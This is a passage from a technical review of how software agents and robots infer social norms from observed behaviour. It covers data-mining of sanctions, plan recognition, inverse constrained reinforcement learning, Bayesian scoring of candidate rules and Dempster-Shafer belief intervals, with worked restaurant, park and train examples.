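Among the unsanctioned customers, only customers 4 and 5 paid and then departed (p-d), and both left a tip in between. The longer sequence p-t-d (pay, tip, depart) therefore scores 100%, which gives the observer a candidate obligation that a customer who has paid must tip the waiter. The sequence e-p-t-d, which adds eating, also scores 100%, so a second candidate is that a customer who has eaten and paid must tip. A sequence that also includes ordering scores only 50%, because the observer did not see customer 5 order.

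Customers 6 and 7 also left no tip and were not sanctioned, but they don't count against the rule because they have not yet paid and left. If the observer had compared the sanctioned customers with all the unsanctioned ones, only half of the comparison group would have tipped. Choosing the comparison group by the shared sequence avoids this problem. This method works only if sequences may have gaps, so that p-t-d counts as containing p-d. In the park example, the events in a sequence had to be adjacent.

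The first step separates the record by pairs of agents, which matters when an agent deals with several others at once. *A data mining approach to identify obligation norms in agent societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues) describes an auction where agent A wins one item from B and another from C. A pays C but not B, and B sanctions A. An observer that kept a single list of A's actions would see that A had paid for an item. The episode for A and B alone shows that A bid, won and was sanctioned without paying.

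The auction example also shows how the algorithm picks up unrelated events. All three sanctioned buyers had bid and won. Six unsanctioned episodes contain the same sequence, and in five of these the buyer went on to pay, so paying after winning scores 83%. With the threshold at 50%, however, the observer finds three more candidates. Two involve receiving an item after winning it, which tends to go along with paying. The third is that a buyer must have received an item before bidding and winning. Two of the three sanctioned buyers had done this, so failing to do it cannot explain the sanctions. The algorithm keeps this candidate because it never checks the longer sequences against the sanctioned episodes. Adding this check, which would be simple, would remove such candidates before the observer had to ask anyone about them.

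### The restaurant simulation

Savarimuthu and colleagues tested the algorithm by placing 50 agents in a virtual restaurant on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. Twenty-five were customers who tipped, 21 were customers who didn't, and four were waiters who punished some of the non-tippers. Every agent tried to infer the norm from what it saw. Savarimuthu made the code public in *Obligation norm identification in multi-agent societies* (2010).

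Agents that could see further identified the tipping norm sooner because they saw more sanctions. A longer history also helped, since a short one may leave out part of what a customer did. An agent with a fixed history length of five needed 99 rounds of inference to find the norm, while one that could lengthen its history whenever it failed needed 28. Being able to change the length made little difference with long histories, but it can still save computation, because an agent that has found the norm can shorten its history until the norm disappears from its results. One agent found the norm with a history of 40, lost it at 35 and lengthened its history again.

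Savarimuthu and colleagues also varied the two thresholds. Their effect on the number of candidates was large:

- With both thresholds at 100%, the agent generated 9 candidate norms.
- With the threshold for sanctioned episodes at 100% and the other at 50%, it generated 35.
- With these two values swapped, it generated 37.
- With both at 50%, it generated 57.

Even the strictest setting produced nine candidate norms in a restaurant where the waiters enforced only one. Agents therefore need to ask other agents about the candidates, and the norm spread faster when each agent could ask a larger number of others.

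The window size had the clearest effect on accuracy. With a window of one event, tipping was the only candidate in 5% of the rounds and one of several in 65%, and the agent missed it in the remaining 30%. The share of rounds in which tipping was the only candidate rose to 30% with a window of two, 55% with three and 85% with five. A longer shared sequence probably helps because it picks out a more similar comparison group. An observer that knows only that the sanctioned customers departed has little information, but one that knows they ordered, ate, paid and departed can compare them with customers who did all of that. A window of ten brought no further improvement, because at most five events come before a sanction in this restaurant. Each percentage comes from 20 rounds, so small differences would mean little.

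A larger window also let the agent learn more of the customary order of events. With a window of one, it mostly learned that tipping follows paying, but with five it could recover the whole visit from arrival to departure. This helps a newcomer, who has to know when to tip as well as that tipping is expected. However, the sequence does not show which steps the waiters enforce and which simply happen in that order.

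The simulation made the observer's task easier. The waiters punished people only for failing to tip, the observer recognised every action correctly, and the true norm had exactly the form that the algorithm searches for. The results are therefore better evidence of which settings matter than of how well the method would work in a real restaurant.

### Where the method breaks down

Harmless events that come before every sanction are a problem in both studies. Savarimuthu and colleagues tried to remove some of them with a pruning step, in which the observer deletes any event that makes up more than, say, half of its whole record. In the park, this removes moving, which agents do most of the time. It doesn't remove eating, which is less frequent but still precedes littering. Pruning can also delete the violation itself, for example if the group forbids walking on the grass and the observer records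 this only as "move".

The observer could do better by counting the meals that nobody punished. In the first park simulation, half of the agents never littered and the other half littered after about half of their meals, so roughly a quarter of all meals led to litter. A sanction was therefore about four times as likely after littering as after a meal. Methods that assign probabilities to candidate rules can use this difference, but the prohibition algorithm cannot because it keeps only the episodes that end in a sanction.

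A second problem is that the observer doesn't know in advance whether it is looking for a prohibition or an obligation. If it searched the restaurant record for prohibitions, it would find that every sanctioned customer had paid and conclude that paying might be forbidden. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* recommends looking for obligations first, so that the observer can explain those sanctions before it considers whether the events preceding them are forbidden, but leaves this for future work. Searching in that order may not be enough. Most litterers in the park escape punishment and then walk on, so a search for obligations there could suggest that anyone who litters must keep moving. *Obligation and Prohibition Norms Mining Algorithm for normative multi-agent systems* (2013) presents an algorithm for detecting both kinds of norm from events that bring rewards or penalties.

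The observer can also identify the cause of a sanction only if it lies within the window. Savarimuthu and colleagues mention a speeding driver who receives a fine two days later. By then the observer may have forgotten the speeding, and even if it hasn't, thousands of other events have happened since. It could remember further back by recording only important events, but to choose these it would already need some idea of what the group cares about. In the restaurant simulation, an action that continues over several steps counts as one event, so the window reaches further back. But this would hide a rule about repetition, such as the one in the auction house.

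Some sanctions give the observer nothing to recognise. If the residents of the care home quietly think less of a visitor, or stop inviting him to play cards, the robot has no yell or head-shake to start its search from. The researchers acknowledge that even visible sanctions are hard to recognise, and that their agents have this ability built in. The simulations therefore skip the step of recognising a sanction, which may be much of the difficulty in a real case.

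Even a recognisable sanction may not reflect a norm. Savarimuthu and colleagues did not test how the observer copes with a rogue agent that punishes others at random, although they expect that asking punishers for their reasons would expose such an agent. The waiters in the restaurant lose the tip themselves, so their anger is weaker evidence of a shared norm than a bystander's would be. The researchers suggest letting customers who tip impose sanctions too, but mainly because they expect this to establish the norm faster.

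The candidate rules are also coarse. A newcomer can learn from the algorithm that it should tip, but not whether to leave 10% or 20%, and a winning bidder can learn that it must pay, but not whether the money is due within the hour or by tomorrow. Two observers who have seen different payments may agree that the winner must pay but disagree about the deadline. This is partly because the record contains few kinds of event. Andrighetto and colleagues point out that the agents in these studies had only four or eight actions to choose from. Recording amounts and times as separate events would allow more precise rules, but each event would be rarer and there would be many more sequences to count.

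Finally, the method needs people to break the rules. If everyone in the park uses the bins, the observer has no episodes to search. After a single sanction, with a window of three different events, every sequence in the episode scores 100%, so the observer can't rank them. Rare punishment also slows the method down. In one park simulation, the agents that objected to littering punished 25% of cases, while those that objected to eating punished only 5%. An observer that entered a society with both kinds of punisher identified the norm against littering first. For an obligation such as tipping, the observer needs to see some customers who tip and some who leave without tipping.

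## Inferring rules from what other agents avoid

Residents of the care home could cut through the staff room to get to the garden, but they all take the long corridor. The robot has never seen anyone reprimanded for using the shortcut, because nobody uses it. An observer that learns norms from sanctions would learn nothing here. Oren and Meneguzzi designed their method for groups like this, whose members comply with their norms. Their observer works out what an agent is trying to achieve, lists the other ways of achieving it, and notes what the agent passed up.

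### Comparing a plan with its alternatives

The method relies on a plan library, which records the ways of carrying out each task. Flying to Paris, for example, breaks down into buying a ticket, getting to the airport and taking the flight. Getting to the airport breaks down further, until only single actions remain. Oren and Meneguzzi assume that all agents share one library and that the observer knows it. A plan recogniser infers the larger task from a sequence of actions, much as a parser recovers a sentence's grammar from its words.

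For each run of actions that it sees, the observer goes through four steps:

1. It identifies the agent's goal and the plan the agent followed.
2. It records everything the agent did or passed through as definitely not forbidden.
3. It keeps as candidate obligations only those things that agents have done every time they carried out the same task.
4. It generates every other plan with the same starting point and goal. Anything in these plans that the agent left out becomes a candidate prohibition, unless the observer has already recorded it as not forbidden.

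Suppose travellers from Hamburg to Milan can change trains in Basel, in Zurich, in Munich, or in both Munich and Verona. A rule that the observer doesn't know forbids changing in Zurich.

| Journey | Where the traveller changes | Candidate obligations | Candidate prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basel | Basel | Zurich, Munich, Verona |
| 2 | Munich | None | Zurich, Verona |
| 3 | Munich and Verona | None | Zurich |
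| 4 | Zurich, against the rule | None | None |

After three journeys, the observer has found the rule. If the rule had required everyone to change in Basel, Basel would have stayed in the third column. Strictly speaking, Milan belongs there too, because every journey ends in Milan. The algorithm does not check whether an agent had any alternative to what it did, and Oren and Meneguzzi leave a filter for such cases to future work. They also note that if every route to a place passes through somewhere forbidden, no agent reaches that place, so the observer lists it as forbidden too. They consider this harmless, since an agent that obeys the norms could not get there anyway.

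### What happens when somebody breaks the rule

The fourth traveller in the table breaks the rule, and the observer records Zurich as not forbidden. The observer never removes anything from that record, so it won't infer the prohibition again even if ten thousand later travellers avoid Zurich. A single omission likewise permanently removes a candidate obligation from the list.

Oren and Meneguzzi's extension replaces these lists with two counters for every possible norm, one for evidence in favour and one for evidence against. The observer accepts a prohibition if nobody has broken it or if the ratio of evidence for to evidence against exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 and one traveller in 20 changes in Zurich. The ratio is 19 to 1, so the observer still accepts the prohibition on changing there. But if two of the 20 change in Verona, which is allowed but slow, the ratio is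 18 to 2 and the observer wrongly infers that changing in Verona is prohibited too. The counters do not measure how many travellers would have changed in Verona without a rule.

The published pseudocode also seems to have a gap. It never increases the count against an obligation, so anything an agent has ever done remains a candidate obligation. The only exception is when the observer also lists the same behavior as forbidden, in which case it drops both the obligation and the prohibition.

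The counters take up a lot of memory. With 100 tasks and 1,000 states, there are 220,000 possible norms, because a norm can be of two types, apply in 100 contexts and concern any of 1,100 tasks or states. Each state is a complete description of the world, so 20 true-or-false facts produce over a million states and about 210 million possible norms. Oren and Meneguzzi suggest ways to compress the tables, but Cranefield and colleagues, including both of them, later called the extension too memory-intensive for any reasonably sized domain.

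### Tests of the method

In unpublished work, Oren and Meneguzzi had a newly arrived agent watch drivers on a simulated road network. When all the drivers complied, the agent identified the prohibited and obligatory places and manoeuvres, but it inferred many false obligations if it had seen only a few journeys. *Norm Recognition in Multi-agents Systems*, a master's thesis by Lazzarin that Oren supervised, reports a more detailed test. The map had 16 junctions and 30 permitted one-way roads, and the program added five forbidden roads at random. In each run, three drivers who never broke the rules made 400 moves between them. Lazzarin did 40 runs for each setting.

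An observer that saw every move found nearly all five forbidden roads. One that saw every second move found 3.7 on average, and one that saw every third move found 1.4. One that saw every fourth move usually found one or none. Observers that saw fewer moves found fewer roads because they had to guess the moves they missed. For example, a driver seen at junction 9 and, two moves later, at junction 11 may have gone through junction 10 or 13. The observer picks one of these routes at random, and if that route includes a forbidden road, it permanently treats the road as allowed.

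The observer rarely mistook a permitted road for a forbidden one. Nearly all of these mistakes involved the same few roads, which were so inconvenient that no driver wanted to use them.

Cranefield and colleagues tested the threshold version on a random graph of 35 places, and it performed much worse. Even when agents almost always complied, the observer had inferred about 28 norms after five observations, and these ruled out every plan that complied with the true norms. The test disadvantaged the method in two ways. The threshold was 0.5, so the observer could accept a prohibition on a place that agents avoided just over half as often as they visited it. The true norms also took forms the researchers had chosen for their own approach, which converts the comparison of plans into a probability and so tolerates violations.

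### Constraints in reinforcement learning

Avoiding an attractive shortcut is better evidence of a rule than avoiding a long detour, but methods based on counting treat both alike. Researchers in reinforcement learning have developed methods that account for the difference. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward, a numerical score for how well it is doing. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from an agent's behaviour. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) instead assumes that the observer already knows the reward, and infers constraints from the agent's behaviour. Constraints are states, actions or features that the agent has to avoid.

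Let ξ be a trajectory (a complete sequence of states and actions), R(ξ) its total reward and C a set of constraints. Scobee and Sastry assume that agents favour trajectories with a high reward but do not always choose the best one:

P(ξ | C) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C) if ξ respects C, and 0 if it does not.

Z(C) is the sum of e^R(ξ) over all trajectories that respect C. The observer looks for the C that makes the observed trajectories, called demonstrations, most probable. The demonstrations' rewards are fixed, so the only way to make them more probable is to reduce Z(C) by ruling out other trajectories. The best constraint therefore excludes the set of trajectories with the greatest total probability, without excluding any demonstration.

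In the train example, suppose the reward is minus the travel time in hours, and the observer has seen four travellers change in Basel and one in Munich. The travel times are invented.

| Change in | Hours | Probability with no constraint | Probability if Zurich is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | 9 | 64% | 0% |
| Basel | 10 | 24% | 67% |
| Munich | 11 | 9% | 24% |
| Munich and Verona | 12 | 3% | 9% |

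The probability of the five journeys is about 0.03% with no constraint and 4.8% if Zurich is forbidden, so the ban makes them about 175 times as likely. Forbidding Verona as well would raise their probability by another 60%, because none of the five went there. An observer that only maximised this probability would always conclude that everything it had not seen was forbidden.

Scobee and Sastry prevent this by adding constraints one at a time, starting with the one that excludes the most probability, and stopping when the improvement falls below a threshold. They measure the improvement per demonstration on a logarithmic scale, which in this example gives 1.03 for Zurich and 0.09 for Verona. With the threshold of 0.1 from their own examples, the observer would accept Zurich and narrowly reject Verona. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes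 a version of the objective that penalizes the number of constraints.

On a grid of 81 cells, the algorithm recovered most of the constraints from 100 demonstrations. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make that move anyway. Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm found the obstacle, along with three constraints that did not exist. Like Oren and Meneguzzi's basic algorithm, it needs demonstrations that contain no violations. If even one traveller changes in Zurich, a ban on Zurich gives that journey a probability of zero, so the observer can't infer the ban.

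Testing states one by one is impractical for a robot whose position and joint angles vary continuously. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains a neural network to give each combination of state and action a value between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). The network is in effect a learned version of the permissibility function w_n. Training alternates between two steps. First, an agent learns to maximize reward under the network's current estimate of the constraints. The network then lowers its values for things this agent does and the demonstrators do not, and raises them for things the demonstrators do. An additional term penalizes forbidding more than necessary.

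The researchers tested this on simulated robots that were not allowed to move too far backwards, including a four-legged one with 113 state variables. Their method matched the demonstrators' performance, but so did an alternative based on imitation. They then transferred the learned constraints to a robot with a different body and task, and to the four-legged robot with two of its legs disabled. Only the robots using the new method's constraints performed as well as an expert. Robots using the alternatives' constraints committed no violations, but the constraints were too restrictive for them to do their tasks properly. A newcomer with its own goals needs constraints that transfer well, because it can't just copy what the others do.

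### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most of these methods assume that all demonstrators want the same thing. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its algorithm, MOCI, sorts trajectories into groups with different preferences, estimates each group's preferences, and marks a state as forbidden if doing so makes the trajectories as a whole more probable. In the test world, some agents liked walking on grass and others on rocks, but none could enter water. On a grid of 25 tiles, MOCI's mean squared error was 0.027, roughly equivalent to less than one wrong tile, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods, or about six and nine wrong tiles. In a separate test over 50 runs, MOCI found 96% of the forbidden tiles, and 87% of the tiles it marked as forbidden were correct.

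It is less clear that separating the preferences caused the improvement. A version of MOCI that assumed a single set of preferences had an error of 0.027 in the 50-run test, compared with 0.023 for the full version, and the results varied widely between runs. MOCI also marked some harmless tiles as forbidden because nobody had visited them.

Many methods for complex robots need examples of unsafe behaviour or must try risky actions during training. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that uses only safe demonstrations. The method learns how the robot moves from these demonstrations, then generates nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward and treats them as probable violations. It also uses a mathematical condition for the best solution under constraints. If a demonstrator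 could have earned more by changing course slightly but did not, a constraint probably prevented it. In simulations of complex robots, the method produced safer behaviour from less data than the best existing methods that learn from fixed datasets. It comes closest to Oren and Meneguzzi's original idea, since its evidence also consists of better alternatives that nobody chose.

Even a constraint that fits the demonstrations well may differ from the rule the demonstrators had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that these methods recover not just the violation itself but all the states from which it has become unavoidable. If the rule is that cars must not hit a wall, the inferred constraint also forbids driving fast towards it from a few metres away. A car with better brakes could safely enter some of those states. An observer that watched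 a heavy, slow-stopping robot might likewise conclude that robots must stay three metres away from residents, when the rule is only that robots must not bump into residents.

### Telling a prohibition from an unknown cost

All of these methods require knowing or estimating what the agents want and what drawbacks each option has for them. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, so researchers generally assume that the rewards are known. Oren and Meneguzzi likewise assume that everyone knows about the potholes in a road. If the observer doesn't know about them, it sees only that drivers avoid the road and may conclude that driving there is forbidden.

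The train example shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. Suppose changing in Zurich is allowed but means a five-hour wait for the next train, which the observer doesn't know. A traveller would then choose Zurich with a probability of 1.2%. The five observed journeys would be 94% as likely as under a ban, so they hardly favour either explanation. The observer would have to see about 250 journeys, none of them through Zurich, before the long wait became less than 5% as likely an explanation as the ban. A longer wait would require even more journeys. A mistake about the travellers' goals causes the same problem. If all five had wanted to have lunch in Basel or Munich, the observer could learn nothing about Zurich from their routes.

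Watching agents with different goals helps with some of these errors. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, a 2025 paper on robot safety, infers a single constraint from demonstrations of several tasks whose rewards are known. If agents with very different tasks all avoid a place, personal preference is a less likely explanation. But potholes are a nuisance to nearly everyone, so drivers with different destinations avoid them just as they avoid a forbidden road. MOCI can estimate how much an agent dislikes rocks because its designers included terrain in each tile's description. If the description left out a hazard that everyone avoids, MOCI could explain the avoidance only by marking the tile as forbidden.

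Scobee and Sastry avoided this problem in their experiment with volunteers. They first recorded people crossing the empty floor, used these recordings to estimate the cost of walking, and then looked for changes once the obstacle was there. A newcomer seldom has such a baseline, because the group already had its norms when the newcomer arrived. It could instead look for agents that the suspected cost does not affect. For example, if heavy trucks that can easily handle potholes also avoid a road, a rule against using it becomes a more likely explanation.

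### What a constraint lacks before it counts as a norm

A constraint inferred from avoidance is at most a candidate norm. Scobee and Sastry use "constraint" for anything "infeasible or prohibited", and their examples include both a speed limit and the limits of a car's engine. Only the speed limit can be a norm, because a driver can break it but can't exceed the engine's limits. In Anwar and colleagues' introductory example, the constraint is a lion on a bridge. The observer sees an expert take a longer route and concludes that the bridge must be avoided "for some unknown reason". This conclusion is enough for an agent that only needs to get across safely.

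Demonstrations from a single expert also can't show that a rule is shared, because the expert may have strict personal habits. Even if everyone avoids something, they might not object if somebody did it. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish compliant behaviour, which can narrow down the candidate norms, from sanctions, which directly show what the community treats as impermissible.

Finally, many norms have conditions that these constraints leave out. The network that Anwar and colleagues trained takes only the current state and action as input. This works for a rule about which door to use, and 12 of the 50 norms in Li and colleagues' test set regulate access. The network could learn the 16 norms about coordination between several agents only if the state also included the other agents, and an obligation such as paying before leaving only if it included past actions.

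A care robot that sees residents avoid the staff room can stay out too, without knowing whether they avoid it because of a rule, a slippery floor or a bad-tempered dog. But before it tells a visitor to turn back, it needs some sign that people in the home would object to the visitor going in, such as a nurse stopping someone at the door.

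## Scoring candidate rules with probabilities

Suppose the care robot has seen residents avoid the staff room, and then sees a nurse stop a visitor at the door. Data mining uses only the nurse's disapproval as evidence, and plan recognition uses only the residents' avoidance. Cranefield and colleagues built an observer that learns from compliance, violations and sanctions together. It gives every candidate norm a score and adjusts the scores after each observation.

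### Comparing each rule with no rule at all

The scores come from Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after new data D:

P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / P(D)

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data, and P(D | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(D) is the overall probability of the data. To calculate it, the observer would normally need a complete list of hypotheses of which exactly one is true. Candidate norms don't form such a list, because a group can have several norms at once and two differently worded norms can require the same behavior. If only two roads lead out of a village, forbidding one has the same effect as requiring the other.

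The researchers get around this by comparing each candidate with a null hypothesis, H₀, that the group has no norms. P(D) then cancels out:

odds of H against H₀ after D = odds before D × P(D | H) / P(D | H₀)

Each observation multiplies a norm's odds by how many times more probable the observation is if the norm holds than if there is no norm. In the experiments, every candidate started with odds of 0.5, so a factor of 98 would raise a candidate's odds to 49. The starting value does not affect the ranking because it is the same for every candidate, but it would matter if an observer adopted only norms with odds above 1.

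Each hypothesis contains a single norm. If the home has one rule about the staff room and another about the remote control, a head-shake over the remote is equally improbable under "only the staff-room rule" and "no rules", so it doesn't change the odds of the staff-room rule. Both rules can therefore reach high odds. But the observer can't score combinations of norms, such as a prohibition with its exceptions. The researchers leave this to future work.

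### Six forms of rule

The observer also needs a list of candidate norms. Cranefield and colleagues represent the world as a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are actions. A plan is a path from a starting node to a goal, and a norm restricts which paths an agent may take. They allow six forms of norm, shown here with invented restaurant examples.

| Form | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
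| eventually(n) | The path must include n | A customer must pay at some point |
| never(n) | The path must not include n | A customer must not enter the kitchen |
| next(c, n) | After c, the next node must be n | After coming in, a customer must wait to be seated |
| not next(c, n) | After c, the next node must not be n | After eating, a customer must not leave straight away |
| eventually(c, n) | After c, the path must include n later on | A customer who has ordered must pay |
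| never(c, n) | After c, the path must not include n later on | A customer who has paid must not order again |

The observer scores every rule of these forms, except "next" rules about steps that the graph does not allow. A graph of 35 nodes produces 70 unconditional rules, 2,380 rules of the last two forms if c and n differ, and two more for each step the graph allows. The observer can't learn a norm of any other form, however strong the evidence, because that norm is not on its list. Some later methods search for rules without a fixed list.

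### What a sanction adds

Take the train journeys from Hamburg to Milan again. Travellers can change in Basel, in Zurich, in Munich, or in both Munich and Verona. The candidate norm is that nobody may change in Munich. One traveller does so, and another passenger shouts at her. The experiments used these probabilities:

- 0.99 that somebody notices a violation
- 0.99 that whoever notices it sanctions it
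- 0.01 that somebody punishes a traveller at any given step for reasons unrelated to a norm

If the norm holds, the shout could be an unrelated punishment or a sanction, so its probability is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98. If there is no norm, the shout can only be an unrelated punishment, which has a probability of 0.01. The shout therefore multiplies the norm's odds by 98. If nobody had shouted, the factor would have been 0.02, because a violation is unlikely to go unpunished in a group that punishes nearly all of them. Steps that do not violate the norm leave its odds unchanged, with or without a shout.

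This solves the problem that the data-mining method had with meals in the park. Suppose an agent eats, then drops a wrapper, and somebody shouts. The shout multiplies the odds of a ban on littering by 98, while the silence after the meal multiplies the odds of a ban on eating by 0.02. If only 6% of violations drew a sanction, the factors would be about 7 and 0.94, and the two rules would take longer to tell apart.

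The calculation assumes that a sanction follows the violation immediately. If the shout comes one step late, the observer treats the littering as an unpunished violation and the shout as unrelated. The odds of the true norm then fall to a fiftieth. Cranefield and colleagues note that dropping the assumption would require a more complex likelihood.

They also treat unrelated punishments as random, but people's private dislikes are usually consistent. If one resident shouts at anyone who hums, two shouts multiply the estimated odds of a ban on humming by about 9,600, even if nobody else minds. The researchers suggest giving less weight to sanctions from agents that often punish trustworthy members. Alcaraz (2026) reviews norm-mining techniques in a doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, and considers it an open problem how to tell personal norms from group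 norms by watching a single agent.

### What the choice of route adds

The second likelihood considers only the route and ignores any shouting. It uses a simple model in which a traveller lists all the plans that would get her to her goal and decides whether to comply with the norm. The compliance rate, c, is the probability that she decides to comply. If she does, she picks at random from the plans that don't violate the norm. Otherwise she picks at random from all the plans, and may still choose a compliant route by chance.

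Suppose there are N equally likely plans, of which k comply with the norm. Without a norm, each has a probability of 1/N. With the norm, the probability of a particular violating plan falls to (1 − c)/N, and that of a particular compliant plan rises to c/k + (1 − c)/N. Dividing by 1/N gives the factors:

- for a violation, 1 − c
- for a compliant journey, cN/k + 1 − c

A ban on changing in Munich leaves two of the four routes open, so N = 4 and k = 2. The table shows both kinds of evidence combined, at two compliance rates.

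| What the observer sees | Factor from the signal | Factor from the route, c = 0.99 | Combined | Factor from the route, c = 0.7 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A change in Munich and a shout | 98 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.3 | 29 |
| A change in Munich and no shout | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.3 | 0.006 |
| A change in Basel and no shout | 1 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

At a compliance rate of 99%, a sanctioned violation is almost no evidence for or against the norm. The observer has seen either a violation of a real norm or an unprovoked shout where no norm exists, and each happens about once in a hundred times. At a compliance rate of 70%, violations are common but unprovoked shouts are still rare, so the same event is strong evidence for the norm. At 99.9%, the event would be ten times less likely if the norm existed than if it did not.

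How a violation changes a norm's odds therefore depends on the assumed compliance rate. At a rate of 100%, a single violation permanently reduces the odds to zero, as in Oren and Meneguzzi's basic algorithm. The change also depends on the other probabilities. If unrelated punishments were ten times rarer, the shout in Munich would multiply the odds by about 10 even at a compliance rate of 99%. A newcomer has no obvious way of knowing any of these rates in advance.

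Over many journeys the errors may matter less. Suppose 17 travellers avoid Munich, and three change there and get shouted at. The odds rise by a factor of about 110,000 at the higher compliance rate and 210 million at the lower one, so the observer accepts the norm either way. But if nobody shouts at the three, the odds fall to less than a fiftieth of their starting value at either rate, despite the 17 compliant journeys. Under these settings, nearly every violation of a norm draws a sanction, so an observer using them would miss a rule that people seldom enforce.

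Like plan recognition in the Milan example, the route factors also stop the observer from treating unavoidable steps as obligations. A rule that travellers must visit Milan excludes no plan, so its factor is always 1. Compliance is stronger evidence for rules that exclude more plans. If a rule allowed only one route in 20, each compliant journey would multiply its odds by nearly 20.

Weighting all plans equally is less realistic. Even if changing in Munich added three hours, the observer would double the odds of a ban each time someone went through Basel. The formula allows weights for cost or preference, which the researchers expect to improve the results, but they did not use them in their examples or experiments.

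### Testing the Bayesian observer

The researchers ran each experiment 50 times on a random graph of 35 nodes. The observer watched up to 100 journeys across the graph by a simulated agent that knew the norms. It always adopted the candidates with the highest odds, even if they were less likely than there being no norm. In the comparison with older methods, it adopted about 18 norms, although the scenario contained only seven. The researchers call this conservative, since the observer may give up permitted actions to avoid a violation.

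Because different norms can have the same effect, the researchers scored behaviour instead of counting correctly identified norms. Precision was the share of the observer's own plans that complied with the true norms, so an observer that broke rules scored low. Recall was the share of compliant plans that the observer was willing to carry out, which was low if it ruled out too many permitted plans.

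After 20 observations, with a violation probability of 30%, the results were as follows.

| Method | Norms inferred | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 18 | 67% | 85% |
| Data mining | 16 | 5% | 1% |
| Plan recognition | 25 | 0% | 0% |

Both older methods ruled out almost every compliant plan, and their scores tended to fall with more observed journeys. The Bayesian observer inferred a similar number of norms, but its norms left most compliant plans available.

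Its advantage held across the range of violation rates. With violations at 1%, it reached a precision of 65% and a recall of 96%. When the simulated agents ignored the norms completely, its precision was still 57% and its recall 74%. Their routes then contained no information about the norms, so the observer must have learned from the sanctions.

A precision of 67% still means that a third of the observer's plans broke a norm. With violations at 1%, precision rose only from 63% after the first observation to 65% after the twentieth, while recall rose from 43% to 96%. The observer had mostly learned to stop rejecting plans that broke no norm. The comparison also lacks an agent that ignores norms. Such an agent would have a recall of 100%, and its precision would show what share of plans comply by chance.

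Cranefield and colleagues tested the value of sanctions separately. With a violation rate of 30%, an observer that could see sanctions had higher precision but lower recall than one that couldn't, possibly because unrelated punishments led it to reject some harmless plans. In the paper's conclusion, they instead credit sanctions with improving recall, which does not match this result. An earlier summary of their work reported better figures from different tests, in which agents behaved compliantly at least 70% of the time when there were many norms and up to 99% when there were few.

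The researchers acknowledge that the older methods may be less able to detect norms written in these six forms. They consider the comparison valid because it measured behaviour, but an agent that can't represent a rule will find it harder to comply with it. The Bayesian observer had another advantage because the simulated agents made decisions exactly as its likelihood assumes. The data-mining method may also have been run without the important step of asking other agents about the candidate norms, since the description of the comparison does not mention it. The experiments show that combining the evidence works well when the observer's model of the group is right, but they don't show what happens when the model is wrong.

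### Keeping ignorance apart from disagreement

When a sanctioned violation multiplies the odds by 0.98, the observer's belief barely changes. A single probability does not show whether the observer lacks evidence or has evidence on both sides. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle record this difference using Dempster-Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability theory in which an observer can leave part of its belief uncommitted.

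Suppose the question is whether talking is permitted in a library. The observer divides a total weight of 1 between "yes", "no" and "yes or no", where the last part represents ignorance. Its belief that talking is permitted is the weight on "yes". The plausibility is everything except the weight on "no". Together they form an interval:

- [0, 1] means that the observer has no evidence.
- [1, 1] means that talking is certainly permitted.
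- [0, 0] means that it is certainly not permitted.
- [0.27, 0.64] means a weight of 0.27 on "yes", 0.36 on "no" and 0.37 uncommitted.

The observer can also leave open which kind of norm applies. Olson and Forbus use the same theory in their system for learning norms from sentences. In their example, a child sees another child throw peanut shells on a restaurant floor, and nobody objects. Throwing them is apparently not forbidden, but it could be optional or obligatory. The observing child can assign weight to "optional or obligatory" without dividing it between the two.

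Sarathy and colleagues update both ends of the interval with a weighted average of the old value and the new evidence. Suppose the old value has a weight of 0.9 and the new evidence 0.1. Starting from [0, 1], one person who clearly permits talking changes the interval to [0.1, 1], and a second changes it to [0.19, 1]. If a third person forbids it, the interval becomes [0.17, 0.9].

The test data came from a survey described in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017). Participants looked at pictures of everyday scenes and judged whether certain actions were permitted there. Half of the actions were typical of the scene and half came from other scenes. Participants accepted 97% of the typical actions but only 66% of the others, so an algorithm that ignored the setting would have learned the wrong norms.

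In the main test, two simulated agents moved from a library into a boardroom and received the participants' judgments one at a time. Agent 1 always knew which room it was in, but Agent 2 was unsure near the doorway, so it counted the judgments it received there towards both rooms.

| Action and place | Participants who permitted it | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in the library | 100% | [0.63, 1.00] | [0.75, 0.97] |
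| Talking in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.00] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Using computers in the boardroom | No data | [0, 1] | [0.13, 0.99] |

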